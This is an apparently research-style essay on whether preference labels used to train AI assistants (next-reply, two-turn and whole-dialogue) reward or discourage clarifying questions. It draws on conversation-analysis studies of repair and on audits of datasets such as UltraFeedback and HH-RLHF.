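# Do preference labels on whole dialogues reward or punish clarifying questions?

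## Clarifying questions and the labels used to train assistants

A clarifying question is one that an AI assistant asks before doing a task, to find out which of several readings of a request the user means. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, give the example of a user who asks how many basketball national championships Louisville has. The University of Louisville has a men's team and a women's team, and the user has not said which they mean. An assistant could assume the men's team and reply with a number, or it could first ask "Men's or women's?" Guessing saves an exchange if the user meant the men's team, but otherwise the user may accept the wrong number without noticing, because a bare number does not show which team it counts.

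An assistant can also answer for both teams. This adds no extra turn but makes the reply longer, which is inconvenient on a small screen or over a car's speaker. Guessing is therefore a fault only when a question would have served the user better. Carrying out a request on an assumed reading in such cases is over-compliance.

Assistants have tended strongly to guess what a user means instead of asking. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, show that GPT-4 and Gemini both assumed one sense of "football" when answering a question about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models identified 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. This somewhat overstates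 their ability to recognise ambiguity, since several also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. When given the same questions to answer, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

Su and Cardie blame training because models learn to produce whatever human annotators rate as helpful, and a question does not look helpful. Zhang and colleagues suspect, more specifically, that annotators judge a reply before anyone has seen how the conversation continues. Both explanations are conjectures about how companies train their models. Their plausibility depends on what a label contains and how training uses it.

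### From labels to behaviour

A preference label is a recorded judgement that one response, or one conversation, is better than another. In a typical set-up, a paid worker types a message, sees two candidate replies and picks the more helpful and honest one, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Some developers also ask how much better it is. For Meta's Llama 3 models, annotators chose among four levels, from marginally to significantly better, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, which is why developers ask for comparisons.

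A reward model turns these choices into scores. It is a language model with a modified output: it takes in the conversation so far, x, and a reply, y, and returns a single number, r(x, y). Developers usually link scores to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

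Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). Suppose raters picked the direct answer over a clarifying question in 80 of 100 similar pairs. The best-fitting lead for the direct answer is then ln(80/20), or about 1.4.

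In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the model it started as, so the algorithm maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures that drift.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. If π(y | x) is the probability that the assistant gives reply y, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, DPO minimises

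−log σ( β log [π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x)] ).

DPO widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected reply, and it changes the model most on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. For Llama 3, Meta used a reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled replies as further training material, then applied DPO. In a pipeline like that, a clarifying question can lose out twice, first if the reward model scores another reply higher and again if the question is the rejected reply in a DPO pair.

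These formulas use only x and y. The user's next message and the quality of the assistant's reply to it would have come later, so they can affect training only if the rater considered them when choosing. The label also doesn't record the rater's reason. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things that a reward model combines into one number. A rater who rejects a question because it was needless gives the same label as one who rejects it because it looked unfinished.

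### Three units of judgement

Raters can judge the Louisville exchange at different points. For a next-reply label, the rater compares only the two immediate replies, the number for the men's team and "Men's or women's?" For a two-turn label, which Zhang and colleagues proposed as "double-turn" preference, the rater answers the question and sees the number the assistant then gives before comparing. A whole-dialogue label is a single comparison or score of a finished conversation of any length.

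When a chatbot lacks the information to respond well, it can either answer anyway or ask for details. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that a rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing how the user reacts and how the chatbot's next reply changes as a result. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) make the same point formally in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on multi-turn interaction, where they define the quality of a turn partly by how it shapes the turns after it. They also distinguish interactive tests from tests on fixed transcripts, where the model's reply has no effect on what the user says next. Only interactive tests can therefore measure the value of a clarifying question.

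Developers mostly don't wait to see how a conversation continues before collecting preferences on its replies. According to Lambert, they normally collect a preference only on the final prompt of a conversation. Sometimes they collect one on every reply, and the conversation continues from the chosen reply.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators. The conversation before each judged reply averages 3.5 turns, but annotators judged only the final assistant reply. The user messages came from logs of real chats, but the researchers replaced the earlier assistant turns with new text from other models. Later user messages therefore respond to assistant turns that were removed. If a replacement turn asked a clarifying question, the next user message would rarely answer it, so even the earlier conversation gives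 annotators few chances to see a question prove useful.

At every turn, Anthropic's workers picked the reply "with which to proceed", which yielded about four comparisons in a typical conversation. Llama 3's annotators did much the same over dialogues that averaged 3.8 turns, and Meta then split each dialogue into separate examples, one per turn. Although these dialogues have several turns, each label applies only to the next reply. When one reply asks a clarifying question and the other guesses what the user meant, a worker who picks the guess never sees what the question would have led to. If the worker picks the question and the assistant then gives an excellent answer, the label rewarding that answer doesn't apply to the question.

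### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the likeliest reading is the right one, r the cost to the user of correcting a wrong guess, and c the cost of a question that always settles the matter. Count the right answer, delivered at once, as worth 1. A guess earns 1 with probability p. With probability 1 − p it earns only 1 − r, because the user has to come back with something like "No, I meant the women's team" (conversation analysts call such a correction a repair). On average,

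value of guessing = p + (1 − p)(1 − r) = 1 − (1 − p)r
value of asking = 1 − c

so the assistant should ask when c is below (1 − p)r.

Suppose r = 0.5 and c = 0.1. Asking is then worth 0.90 whatever the value of p, while guessing is worth 0.80 at p = 0.6 and 0.95 at p = 0.9. Asking is therefore better than guessing when p is below 0.8, and worse when p is above it.

Berant and colleagues build the same trade-off into a training reward, which is the accuracy of the final answer minus a penalty of α for each question and β for each word of the final answer. Asking increases the expected reward when it raises expected accuracy by more than α. Answering for both teams increases it when the gain in accuracy exceeds β times the number of added words. Their simulated user accepts any answer without correcting it, so a wrong guess loses all credit for accuracy. In the notation above, r = 1, and with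 c = 0.1 the break-even point rises to p = 0.9.

The assumption that a question always settles the matter favors asking. If a question does so only with probability q, and the assistant otherwise falls back on its guess, asking is worthwhile when c is below q(1 − p)r. With the numbers above, a question that works half the time only breaks even at p = 0.6. The value of r also varies a good deal. A wrong basketball statistic is easy to fix once the user notices it, but a wrongly deleted folder may not be.

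A rater who sees nothing after the two Louisville replies, and who like the guessing assistant took the request to be about the men's team, will judge the guess correct and value it at 1. The question is worth at most 1 − c, and only if the rater imagines the rest of the conversation going well. At worst, it looks like no answer at all. Since 1 is greater than 1 − c for any positive c, the rater picks the guess whether p is 0.6 or 0.9. The rater's choice doesn't depend on the chance of being wrong, so an assistant can't learn the break-even point from labels like these. Zhang and colleagues expect this bias towards "complete but presumptuous answers". Experiments are needed to show how closely real raters resemble this one.

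Many raters will probably share the guessed reading, since it is by definition the most likely one. Anthropic's workers wrote their own messages and knew what they meant, so some of them would have caught a wrong guess. The annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference judged replies to other people's messages and had to interpret those messages themselves. Filtering that dataset may also have removed some disagreement. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per item, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the item if even those were far apart. If three of five raters assume the men's team and rate the guess better, while two assume the women's team and rate the question better, the procedure keeps the three judgements and discards the other two, even though the split was the best available evidence that the request was ambiguous.

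When raters see the user's answer to a clarifying question, their labels can reflect p, the probability that a direct answer guesses the user's meaning correctly, but they still leave out c, the burden of the extra turn. Zhang and colleagues rank a question by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted, and favour the direct answer only in a tie. Suppose nine out of ten users mean the men's team. Guessing the men's team scores 90%, and a question that always works scores 100%, so asking gets the preferred label at p = 0.9, even though the burden of the extra turn should have made the direct answer the better choice.

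It is not yet known whether labels on whole dialogues teach an assistant both to ask at 0.6 and to guess at 0.9. The answer may depend on the design, because "whole-dialogue label" covers several different procedures. Lang and colleagues use a preference between two complete conversations. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025), five language models compare two dialogues on ten dimensions and then overall, with "Fair" as the verdict for ties. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) describes a numerical score that credits success and deducts for extra turns. K2-Think V2 often identified what the user wanted, but its score was strongly negative because it took so many turns.

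Designs of this kind do give different results in practice. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five ways of having people judge chatbots, some turn by turn and some at the end, and found that none was best overall. Comparing whole conversations worked best when differences between two models emerged only after several turns, as happens with a clarifying question. However, the chatbots were making small talk and the raters were choosing a partner for a long conversation, so the result applies only loosely to requests for help.

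The arithmetic above shows how two reasonable training methods could teach opposite behaviors. Suppose again that p = 0.6, and that a rater always picks the conversation that served the user better. In 60 cases out of 100 the guess is right, and the guessing conversation wins narrowly, 1 against 0.90. In the other 40 it loses by more, 0.50 against 0.90. A method that trains for the higher win rate, as the main algorithm of Lang and colleagues does, would teach the assistant to guess. A method that averages numerical scores would compare 0.80 with 0.90 and teach it to ask. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to whole conversations could favor either behavior. It infers the size of a difference from how often raters disagree about it, so it would favor asking only if raters often disagreed about the small difference and mostly agreed about the large one.

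## How people repair misunderstanding in conversation

The values of r and c in the arithmetic above were made up. In ordinary conversation, a listener who isn't sure what a speaker meant faces the same choice: ask, or carry on and risk a correction. Conversation analysts have used recordings and detailed transcripts to study how people handle this since the early 1970s. They call whatever speakers do to fix a problem of speaking, hearing or understanding "repair".

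### Who starts a repair and who completes it

The standard account comes from Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977). They studied a large collection of taped conversations and chose the word "repair" over "correction" because many of their cases contained no mistake. For example, a speaker who searches for a friend's name is making a repair without having said anything wrong.

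Starting a repair and completing it are separate steps. Speakers often do both themselves within a single sentence. When the listener starts the repair, analysts call it other-initiated, and the original speaker usually completes it. In one transcript, Ken refers to a waitress as a "waider". Al says "Wait-er?" and Ken answers "Waitress, sorry." Al evidently knew the right word, but he only pointed out the problem and let Ken fix it.

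The chances to start a repair come in a regular order. The speaker can start one during the turn or in the brief pause after it, the listener can start one in the next turn, and the speaker gets another chance after that. Listeners rarely break in early, and they often leave a slight gap before asking, which gives the speaker a little longer to notice the trouble. As a result, speakers correct themselves far more often than other people correct them. Schegloff and colleagues describe this as a preference for self-correction. They mean a structural preference, which is a tendency in conversation towards one kind of next move, seen in the order and timing of turns. It doesn't mean that anybody likes the move, and it is unrelated to preference labels.

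The preference limits corrections much more than questions. A listener who offers a replacement word usually softens it into a guess, such as "You mean narrow?", whereas Schegloff and colleagues found no comparable restriction on asking in the next turn. They also argued that a listener who understands a turn well enough to correct it understands it well enough to reply, and so should reply, which listeners overwhelmingly do. People are free to ask, but they seldom ask about a problem that doesn't stop them from replying.

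### A question inside a request

When someone responds to a question with another question, the first question stays open. Gail Jefferson named such detours side sequences in 1972, and in the same year Schegloff described one type, insertion sequences. Clark and Schaefer (1989) explain in *Contributing to Discourse* why the detour isn't a refusal to answer. A question makes an answer the expected next move, and if the listener has to clear something up first, the answer becomes the expected next move again as soon as the detour ends.

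Clark and Schaefer study more broadly how people build shared knowledge as they talk. For what a speaker says to become shared, both people must come to believe that the listener has understood it well enough for their current purposes. This process is called grounding. In Clark and Schaefer's model, each contribution has a presentation phase, in which the speaker says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the listener gives evidence of having understood it. The evidence may be a nod, an "uh huh", a repetition or a suitable next move.

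One of their examples, from a corpus of recorded British conversations, takes four moves. In the presentation, speaker A asks what they should do about "this boy". B replies "Duveen?" B has evidently heard the words and understood that A wants a decision, but isn't certain which boy A means. Naming one shows A what B is unsure of and gives A something to confirm. A says "m", a British form of "yes". B then proposes to write with apologies for not being able to teach at the institute. This proposal shows that B took in the "m", and it ends the clarification. Because it is a suitable answer, it is also evidence that B understood the original question.

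Even then, A could still object that B had answered the wrong question. Another speaker in the corpus does this when told that a surveyor evaluates a property, because he had wanted to know who decides the price it will sell at. According to Clark and Schaefer, people can tell only in retrospect at what point a question was understood, once the reply has passed without objection.

### Going ahead and being corrected

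An objection like the one about the surveyor is a third-position repair, which Schegloff (1992) analysed in detail in *Repair after Next Turn*. The misunderstood turn comes first, the reply that reveals the misunderstanding second and the correction third. In one example, at a civil defence headquarters, Annie asks the chief engineer, Zebrach, which ones are closed and which are open. He thinks she is asking about shelters and starts pointing them out. She interrupts to say she means the roads. Zebrach says "Oh!" and, after eight seconds, checks that she wants to know about the closed ones. This time he waits for her to confirm before he begins to list them.

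In corrections of this type, the speaker typically begins with "no", rejects the wrong reading ("I don't mean X") and supplies the right one ("I mean Y"). The listener can then answer the original request again. Occasionally the listener notices the mistake first. In one case, a visiting researcher, Marty, asks the receptionist whether she has a calendar, and she reaches for the one on her desk, thinking that he wants to look something up. When he asks for one that hangs on the wall, she says "Oh, you want one."

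Schegloff calls these late repairs the last defence of mutual understanding that conversation systematically provides. People can still sort out a misunderstanding later, as in the rare case examined in *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space* (Ekberg, 2012), but the usual sequence of turns doesn't prompt them to.

Speakers can correct a misunderstanding after hearing the reply (third-position repair) only if the reply shows how the listener understood the request. Zebrach's pointing showed this, but the bare number in the Louisville example does not, so a user who meant the women's team can't tell that they were misunderstood. A similar misunderstanding went unnoticed on an American radio phone-in during the Vietnam War. A caller claimed that US troops were "there" for the United Nations, meaning Korea, while the host thought he meant Vietnam. Each thought the other was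 badly informed, and by the end of the call they were almost shouting. They discovered the confusion only because the caller rang back later with a page reference from the World Almanac.

Speakers who do notice a misunderstanding may also let it go. In another of Schegloff's transcripts, Betty asks whether Ann's husband has gone golfing, and Ann answers as though the question were about herself. Betty sympathises, then asks about the husband again as if for the first time. A search of that transcript for "No, I meant" would find nothing. Schegloff warns that the absence of repair does not guarantee that the reply rested on an acceptable understanding. The same warning applies to a chat log in which the user never complains.

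### Other-initiated repair in twelve languages

The early studies relied on English examples and did not measure how often listeners ask for clarification. For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues filmed informal conversation among families and friends in twelve languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Icelandic, Siwu and Argentine Sign Language. They found 2,053 cases of other-initiated repair in 48.5 hours of talk, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

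Three forms accounted for an average of 92% of the cases in each language. An open request, such as "Huh?", shows that there is a problem but not where it is. A restricted request, such as "Who?", is about one part of what the speaker said. A restricted offer, such as "You mean Anna?", gives the speaker a possible answer to confirm.

Schegloff and colleagues had already noticed that English speakers tend to use the more specific forms. One speaker starts to repeat the word "til", breaks off, and asks whether the other means a week from tomorrow. Another, trying to find out where someone's cousin teaches, goes from "Where" to "Columbia?" to "You mean Manhattan?" The twelve-language data show the same progression. If a first "Huh?" fails, the listener's next attempt has only an estimated 17% chance of also being open.

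Listeners also use open requests such as "Huh?" more when they have reason to have missed something. In the statistical model, the chance of an open request is 78% when noise interfered with the troublesome turn, 76% when the listener was busy with another activity, and 39% without such interference. Dingemanse and colleagues conclude that people choose the most specific form they can. That may be slightly too strong, since 39% is still a lot of open requests. We can't tell from a recording how much a listener had grasped, so some of those listeners may have caught nothing, and others may have chosen an open request because it took less effort. The evidence that people tend to ask specific questions is much firmer than the evidence that they always ask the most specific one they can.

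More specific questions take more work to ask and less to answer. Open requests such as "Huh?" averaged 3.7 written characters, and the speaker typically responds by repeating the whole turn. Restricted requests such as "Who?" averaged 10.4 characters, and the speaker supplies the missing piece. Restricted offers averaged 13.0 characters, and a "yeah" is often enough to answer them. The question and its answer together were about as long as the turn that caused the trouble. If the lengths had been unrelated, the pair would have been about 1.7 times as long.

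### The cost of asking depends on the medium

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, explain such patterns by a principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that people try to minimise the combined work that speaker and listener do to get something across. They list eleven costs. The speaker bears those of planning and producing an utterance, and the listener bears those of receiving and understanding it. They share others, including those of delays, changing speakers, mistakes and repairs.

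How much effort a repair technique takes can depend on the medium. Face to face, changing speakers takes almost no effort, so people can check their understanding often and in small pieces. Where changing speakers is harder, they try to do more within each turn. In email and letters, as Brennan notes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, people establish shared understanding in larger instalments than they do in speech.

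People also do more grounding when a mistake would matter more. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, while friends chatting would rarely repeat a passing remark. In the earlier notation, these callers had a high r, because one wrong digit makes the number useless.

Clark and Brennan's comparison of media long predates chat assistants, but its closest case is a typed conference between two terminals, where messages arrive promptly and in order and both people can reread them, but neither can see or hear the other. Likewise, an assistant can't see a puzzled look halfway through its answer, and the user has to type a reply to each question. On Clark and Brennan's theory, people using such a medium should put more into each turn. For an assistant, that could mean asking two related questions together, or answering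 the most likely interpretation of the request and stating what it assumed.

### What this predicts for preference labels

In the Duveen exchange, a next-reply label would cover only B's question, which contains no decision about the boy. A two-turn label would extend to the fourth move, when B answers about the right person. By Clark and Schaefer's account, it would still end one move too early, because A has not yet had a chance to object. Only a rater who wrote the request could supply A's missing reaction.

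The findings also suggest that labels should distinguish between good and bad questions. A user can answer "Men's or women's?" in one word, but "Could you clarify?" makes them work out what was unclear and rephrase it. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.5, as before, asking is better than guessing only if the question's burden on the user is below 0.1. If that burden is 0.05 for the specific question and 0.2 for the open one, a rater should prefer the specific question to a guess, and a guess to the open question. If most of the questions in a dataset are vague and raters reject them, a reward model could learn to give all questions low scores, unless it also sees enough specific ones to tell them apart.

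Even a wrong guess about what someone meant can be efficient, because the person who rejects it often supplies the right answer at the same time. In one of the 1977 transcripts, a speaker asks whether the other means taking a laxative at night, and the other replies, "No, suppositories." An assistant that asks "You mean the men's team?" would probably find out which team the user wants whether or not its guess is right.

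Human conversation doesn't support a label that rewards every question, since people often go ahead with a guess and let the other person correct them. Counting turns shows why this works. A request and a correct guess take two turns. A request, a wrong guess, a correction and a new answer take four, as do a request, a clarifying question, a reply and an answer. If only the number of turns matters and the user always corrects a wrong guess, guessing is never slower. In the earlier notation, r equals c, so asking would be better only if c were less than (1 − p)c, which is impossible.

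A clarifying question is worth asking only when a wrong guess would do more harm than the question, perhaps because the answer is long, the action is hard to undo or the user never notices the error. Whole-dialogue labels could still teach an assistant to guess too much. A score that rewarded success and deducted a fixed amount per turn would favour guessing whenever users reliably corrected mistakes, even if they had to read a lot to find them.

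### Where chat differs from talk

Annie stopped Zebrach after a few words, but a chat assistant that misreads a request can produce a page of text, and the user may have to read much of it before discovering the wrong assumption. This raises r well above its usual level in speech, which is a reason for an assistant to ask more readily than a person would. But c also rises, because typing an answer takes more effort than saying "m". Whether an assistant should ask more often than people do depends on whether r or c rises more, and that will vary with the task.

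Chat also weakens the obligation both parties feel to complete a repair. Someone who walked away in the middle of a spoken side sequence would seem rude, but a chat user can just close the window. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) found that users of the discussion site often start repairs that nobody completes. This finding is only suggestive, because a public forum differs from a private chat. But if users of assistants behave similarly, many wrong guesses will go uncorrected. An outside rater would then see a request, a confident answer and no complaint, and might well label the conversation a success.

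Effort is also divided differently between a user and an assistant than between two people. Two people minimising their joint work have to count the effort of both, but the assistant's effort in writing a longer message matters little to the user beyond the waiting time and cost. It therefore makes sense for the assistant to do nearly all the work of a repair, by locating the ambiguity and offering the possible readings. But the assistant can also easily answer every reading at length, which leaves the user to find the relevant part.

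Some problems that people repair in speech rarely arise in chat. The rate of one repair every 1.4 minutes includes cases in which the listener misheard, was busy or heard two people talking at once. These causes don't apply to a text assistant, and a user can reread and change a message before sending it. But the assistant normally replies at once, so the user doesn't get the short pause in which a speaker might add "the women's team, I mean".

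The rate is also measured per minute of talk, whereas a comparison with assistants would need the share of ambiguous requests that people asked about. Schegloff limits his account to ordinary conversation and notes that third-position repair appears to be absent from job interviews, so it isn't obvious which human conversations to compare with an assistant's. Even a well-matched rate, say from a library help desk, would only describe how often people ask given how much trouble questions and mistakes cause there. To use it as a training target, a developer would have to show that the trouble caused by a question, relative to that caused by a mistake, is roughly the same for the assistant's users.

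## UltraFeedback: labels that compare single replies

A fairer way to compare people with assistants is to give both the same conversation and look at how each replies. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) did this in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, using written conversations in which one person acted as an expert: a supporter helping someone in distress, an English teacher with a student, or a persuader asking for a donation to charity. They then searched the models' training data for the cause of the differences between people and models. The models are old, so the study is better evidence of what models can learn from next-reply labels than of how assistants behave now.

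### The same conversation, continued by a model

Shaikh and colleagues sampled 100 conversations from each of three datasets. At every expert turn, they gave a model the real conversation up to that point, with an instruction such as "Roleplay a therapist", and the model wrote the next message. The history at the following expert turn contained the human expert's message instead of the model's, so nobody answered any question the model asked.

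GPT-4 then checked each message for three "grounding acts". A clarification checks something the other person has already said, and is the only one of the three that resembles asking "Men's or women's?" In one lesson, a student describes being the leader of the class, like a president or mayor, and the teacher asks "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5, given the same history, remarked that leading a class is a big responsibility. A follow-up asks for more, as when a supporter asks someone whether they are happy about their new job. An acknowledgement, such as "I understand", only signals understanding.

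GPT-3.5 produced on average 77.5% fewer grounding acts than the human experts, the mean of its shortfalls in follow-ups (64.3%), acknowledgements (83.4%) and clarifications (84.8%). The experts themselves rarely clarified, doing so in 3.8% of teachers' turns, 3.1% of supporters' and 0.3% of persuaders'. GPT-3.5 did so in 0.6% of teaching turns and never in the other two settings. Shaikh and colleagues also read a sample of turns in which a person used a grounding act and the model didn't. In 44% of the turns they could classify, the model had left out an expression of empathy, and in only 8% it had failed to resolve a specific ambiguity. The 77.5% figure therefore mostly reflects things other than clarifying questions.

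The percentage of turns that contain an act is its base rate. It doesn't show whether a model asks at the same moments as a person, so Shaikh and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of turns on which the person and the model both ask or both don't, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose the person and the model each ask a clarifying question in 30 turns out of 1,000. They would agree on 94.2% of turns by chance, since usually neither asks. If 10 of their questions fall on the same turns, they agree on 96% and κ is 0.31. If none do, they agree on 94% and κ is −0.03. The base rate is 3% in both cases. A model that never asks scores exactly 0, which is also the average score for one that asks at random.

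GPT-3.5's κ for clarifications averaged 0.002 over the three datasets. Shaikh and colleagues had pairs of mental health workers continue the same 50 support conversations to find out how well two people would agree. The workers' κ for clarifications was 0.48, but that figure is based on only four clarifications, so we don't really know how much agreement to expect from a good model.

### Questions in preferred and dispreferred replies

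UltraFeedback is a widely used preference dataset in which GPT-4 scored four replies to each of 63,967 prompts. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains that in the paired version, the highest-scoring reply is preferred and one of the other three, chosen at random, is dispreferred. Every label is therefore a next-reply label from a language model.

Shaikh and colleagues searched the replies for questions and found them in 13.77% of preferred replies and 18.35% of dispreferred ones. The dataset is large enough that chance is not a plausible explanation. Pairs in which both replies or neither contain a question don't affect this gap, so in every 100 pairs, a reply with a question lost to one without about 4.6 more times than it won. If questions occurred independently in the two replies, a reply with one would beat a reply without one about 42% of the time. The true rate is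 probably lower, because a prompt that draws a question from one model is likely to draw one from another. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, a 42% win rate means the reply without a question gets a reward about 0.3 higher, a much weaker signal than the 1.4 in the earlier invented example of 80 raters in 100.

This count doesn't show that GPT-4 rated replies lower for asking clarifying questions. It includes every question in a reply, even rhetorical ones, quiz questions that the user requested and closing offers such as "Would you like more detail?" It also doesn't control for quality. The preferred reply is the best of four, so if weaker replies contain more stray questions, the gap would appear even if questions had no effect on GPT-4's ratings.

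It is also unclear whether people would have chosen the same replies as GPT-4. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared human and GPT-4-Turbo labels on the same 10,000 pairs from the MultiPref dataset. Both sets of labels favored much the same traits, such as length and structured formatting, but GPT-4-Turbo's did so somewhat more strongly. This suggests that GPT-4's labels are more likely to exaggerate a human preference than to introduce a new one, at least for traits with large effects. A weak preference, such as one for or against questions, could still differ in direction between human and GPT-4 labels.

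### Asking less and asking in the wrong places

To test the effect of training on these labels, Shaikh and colleagues first trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then ran DPO for three passes over UltraFeedback. They saved ten versions along the way and had each continue the emotional support conversations. Agreement with the human supporters showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning but fell during DPO, where the correlation between training steps and agreement (κ) was −0.78 for clarification.

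A correlation of −0.78 means that the decline was fairly steady, but it doesn't measure how large the decline was. In the study's comparison of models, κ for clarification was 0.12 before DPO and 0.10 after it, with margins of error of 0.16 and 0.13. All ten versions come from a single training run, so another run might have shown a different pattern.

Mistral's base rate of clarification moved the other way, from 0.47% of turns before DPO to 0.93% after it. One hundred conversations of 22 messages contain about 1,100 expert turns, so these percentages represent roughly five and ten clarifications, and their margins of error overlap. On this evidence, training on UltraFeedback didn't make Mistral clarify less often, though it may have made it clarify at different moments than a human supporter would. Follow-up questions, however, fell from 20% of turns to 16%.

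Shaikh and colleagues also tested Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human feedback, including Anthropic's helpfulness data and votes on Reddit comments. Grounding acts became 12.1% less frequent on average after DPO and 7.0% less frequent after PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model. These averages again combine three acts, and the figures for clarification alone look different:

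| | Turns with a clarification | κ with human supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 3.05% | |
| Llama 7B before further training | 3.01% | 0.14 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.24% | 0.14 |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 2.11% | 0.05 |
| After fine-tuning and PPO | 2.58% | 0.07 |

PPO made clarifications 15% more frequent, and the average fell only because the other two acts declined. The largest drop in clarifications came from supervised fine-tuning, before the model had learned from any comparisons. Preference training most clearly affected κ, which fell by more than half with either algorithm. Each row is based on only about 20 to 30 clarifications, so none of these differences is reliable, but they agree with the Mistral result, in which the number of questions hardly changed and their placement got worse.

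"Worse" here means less like one particular supporter. Kappa counts a sensible question as a disagreement if that supporter didn't ask one at that point, even though two good supporters may well ask at different times. A low kappa is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than a wrong answer would be.

Still, prompting a model to ask more questions does not necessarily make its questions better. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask clarification questions when it needed to resolve an ambiguity, to use follow-ups, and not to overdo either. Clarifications rose from none to 1.2% of turns, but their κ was −0.02, slightly worse than chance. Follow-ups rose from 11% to 42% of turns, well above the supporters' 28%, and their κ improved from 0.12 to 0.26. The prompt therefore improved the placement of follow-ups but not of clarifications. A label that rewarded every question could easily have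 the same effect.

Things other than labels can also change how often a model asks clarifying questions. When Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages to ambiguous questions, models that had sometimes asked for clarification did so less often. This happened even though their training was the same and the passages couldn't show which reading the user meant.

### Later audits of preference data

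More recent studies have looked at many datasets at once. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven. For each dataset they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down the difference between two replies into a few recognisable features. A language model described each feature in words. A regression then estimated how much the feature changed a reply's chance of winning, with length held constant. Several features concern questions:

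| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Direct advice in place of clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Generic closing question, such as "Anything else?" | +8 |
| PRISM | Follow-up question to clarify or elaborate | −5 |
| Tulu 3 | Request for clarification when information is missing or unclear | +4 |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice with no request for clarification | +31 |
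| Reddit | No follow-up questions | −9 |
| Chatbot Arena | Immediate answer with no clarifying questions | −3 |
| Chatbot Arena | Clarifying questions, context or caveats before the answer | −4 |

HH-RLHF, which contains the Anthropic workers' labels, comes closest to confirming the suspicion about next-reply labels. Replies were less likely to win when they asked a clarifying question instead of giving advice, but more likely to win when they ended with a polite question. Counting all questions together would combine these opposite effects. The pattern is consistent with raters seeing nothing after the reply, since a reply that ends with a question still contains an answer.

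The seven-point effect is small, though, with direct advice winning about 53 or 54 of every 100 such comparisons. Another HH-RLHF feature, asking for clarification instead of giving substantive information, has an estimate of +3, in the opposite direction. Movva and colleagues also found HH-RLHF unusually hard to explain with simple features, which captured only 30% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. They warn that a model trained on this dataset could learn to avoid uncertainty of any kind, when the workers may only have wanted help where help was possible.

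The other datasets don't give a consistent answer. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' replies, asking first and answering at once both have slightly negative estimates, so there is no clear preference. The Reddit data compares comments written by people, and its large effect is for a feature that combines brevity, directness and the absence of a question. Tulu 3 has a positive estimate for a feature that describes asking when the question was necessary. A good label should reward that, but this is a single feature with a small effect, and the regression shows only correlations.

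Movva and colleagues reported no feature about asking questions for two of the seven datasets, Community Alignment and PKU-SafeRLHF. They point out that a dataset can measure a preference only if the two replies differ in the relevant way. When both replies to an ambiguous request guess, the rater has to choose between guesses, and a model can't learn to ask from the label. Assistants could therefore end up rarely asking even if raters have nothing against questions.

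Findeis and colleagues measured a narrower trait, whether a reply ends with a follow-up question. Their score amounts to wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons. It was −0.03 for Chatbot Arena, which means that replies with more of the trait lost three more times than they won in every 100 comparisons. It was +0.02 for MultiPref and +0.04 for PRISM, a set of conversations mostly about contested topics. The UltraFeedback count comes to about −0.05 on the same scale, although it includes questions anywhere in the reply. All four scores are small compared with those for longer replies, which ranged from 0.16 to 0.34 in Chatbot Arena, MultiPref and PRISM.

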